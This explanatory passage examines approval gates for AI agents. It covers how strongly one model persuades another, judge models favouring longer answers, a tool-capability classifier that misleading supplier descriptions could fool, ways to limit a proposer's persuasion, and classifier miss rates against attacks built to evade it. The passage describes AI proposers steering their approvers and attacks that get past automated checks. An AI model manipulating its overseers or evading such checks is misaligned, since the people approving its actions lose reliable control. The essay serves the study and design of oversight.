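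How strongly one model can persuade another depends heavily on which two models are involved. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) estimates this effect, with 400 observations for each pair in one of its test environments. The estimated effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.57 when Claude Opus 4.6 was the persuader, but only 0.08 when Gemini 3.1 was. Gemini 3.1 did better against Gemma 4-31B, a smaller open model, with an effect of 0.49. So an owner who has tested her AI gatekeeper against one proposer can't assume that it will resist a different one.

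Wording alone can affect a model's judgement. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that language models acting as judges tended to favour longer answers even when the extra length added nothing, and sometimes changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. GPT-4 resisted padding much better than weaker models did. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues found that length still mattered with their AI critic.

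Yan's study included a separate test of a model that sorts software tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting files. The model reads only the name, description and input format that the tool's supplier provides. In a simulation of users who had banned a category of action, it let through 14% of the tools that belonged to that category. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, it gave inconsistent answers about what five of them could do. These tools had ordinary descriptions, and a supplier who wanted to mislead the model could presumably cause more errors.

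### Taking persuasion out of the gate

Defenders of the approval gate can argue that a proposer persuades mainly because it is allowed to talk to the approver. The owner could replace conversation with a short form, get evidence from an independent source, and let a program decide where possible. The experiments support much of this argument.

Restricting the conversation makes an AI less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a 200-word message from an AI changed opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation. In 2026, limiting the AI's speed and message length removed its whole advantage over the coached debaters, but it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. A delay before the decision might also help, since only about 40% of the immediate effect in the 2025 experiments remained a month later.

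A form can also correct some framing effects. It could require the proposer to state both how many people will live and how many will die, or to show the combined result of several decisions. When Tversky and Kahneman showed participants the combined result, all 86 chose correctly. However, somebody has to decide which consequences belong on the form, and if the proposer fills it in, the approver also needs another source for the facts.

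Independent evidence limits how much a story can sway people, as long as they agree on what the evidence means. When evidence is open to interpretation, the owner can write down what each possible result would imply before she sees the result. The prosecutor could not then treat both calmness and nervousness as signs of guilt. This protects the owner only from reinterpretation, since a proposer that chooses which tests to run can still steer her, as information design describes.

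Automation removes fatigue. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. But the check is a classifier, and in tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, it initially missed 12% of attacks designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. A deterministic verifier that reads only fixed fields cannot be persuaded, but the specification gap remains, and the proposer can still choose among acceptable submissions.

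People also write the rules and may loosen them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, half of the active users of its command-line tool had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The automated check now sets the broadest ones aside, but if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent cannot make progress, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.
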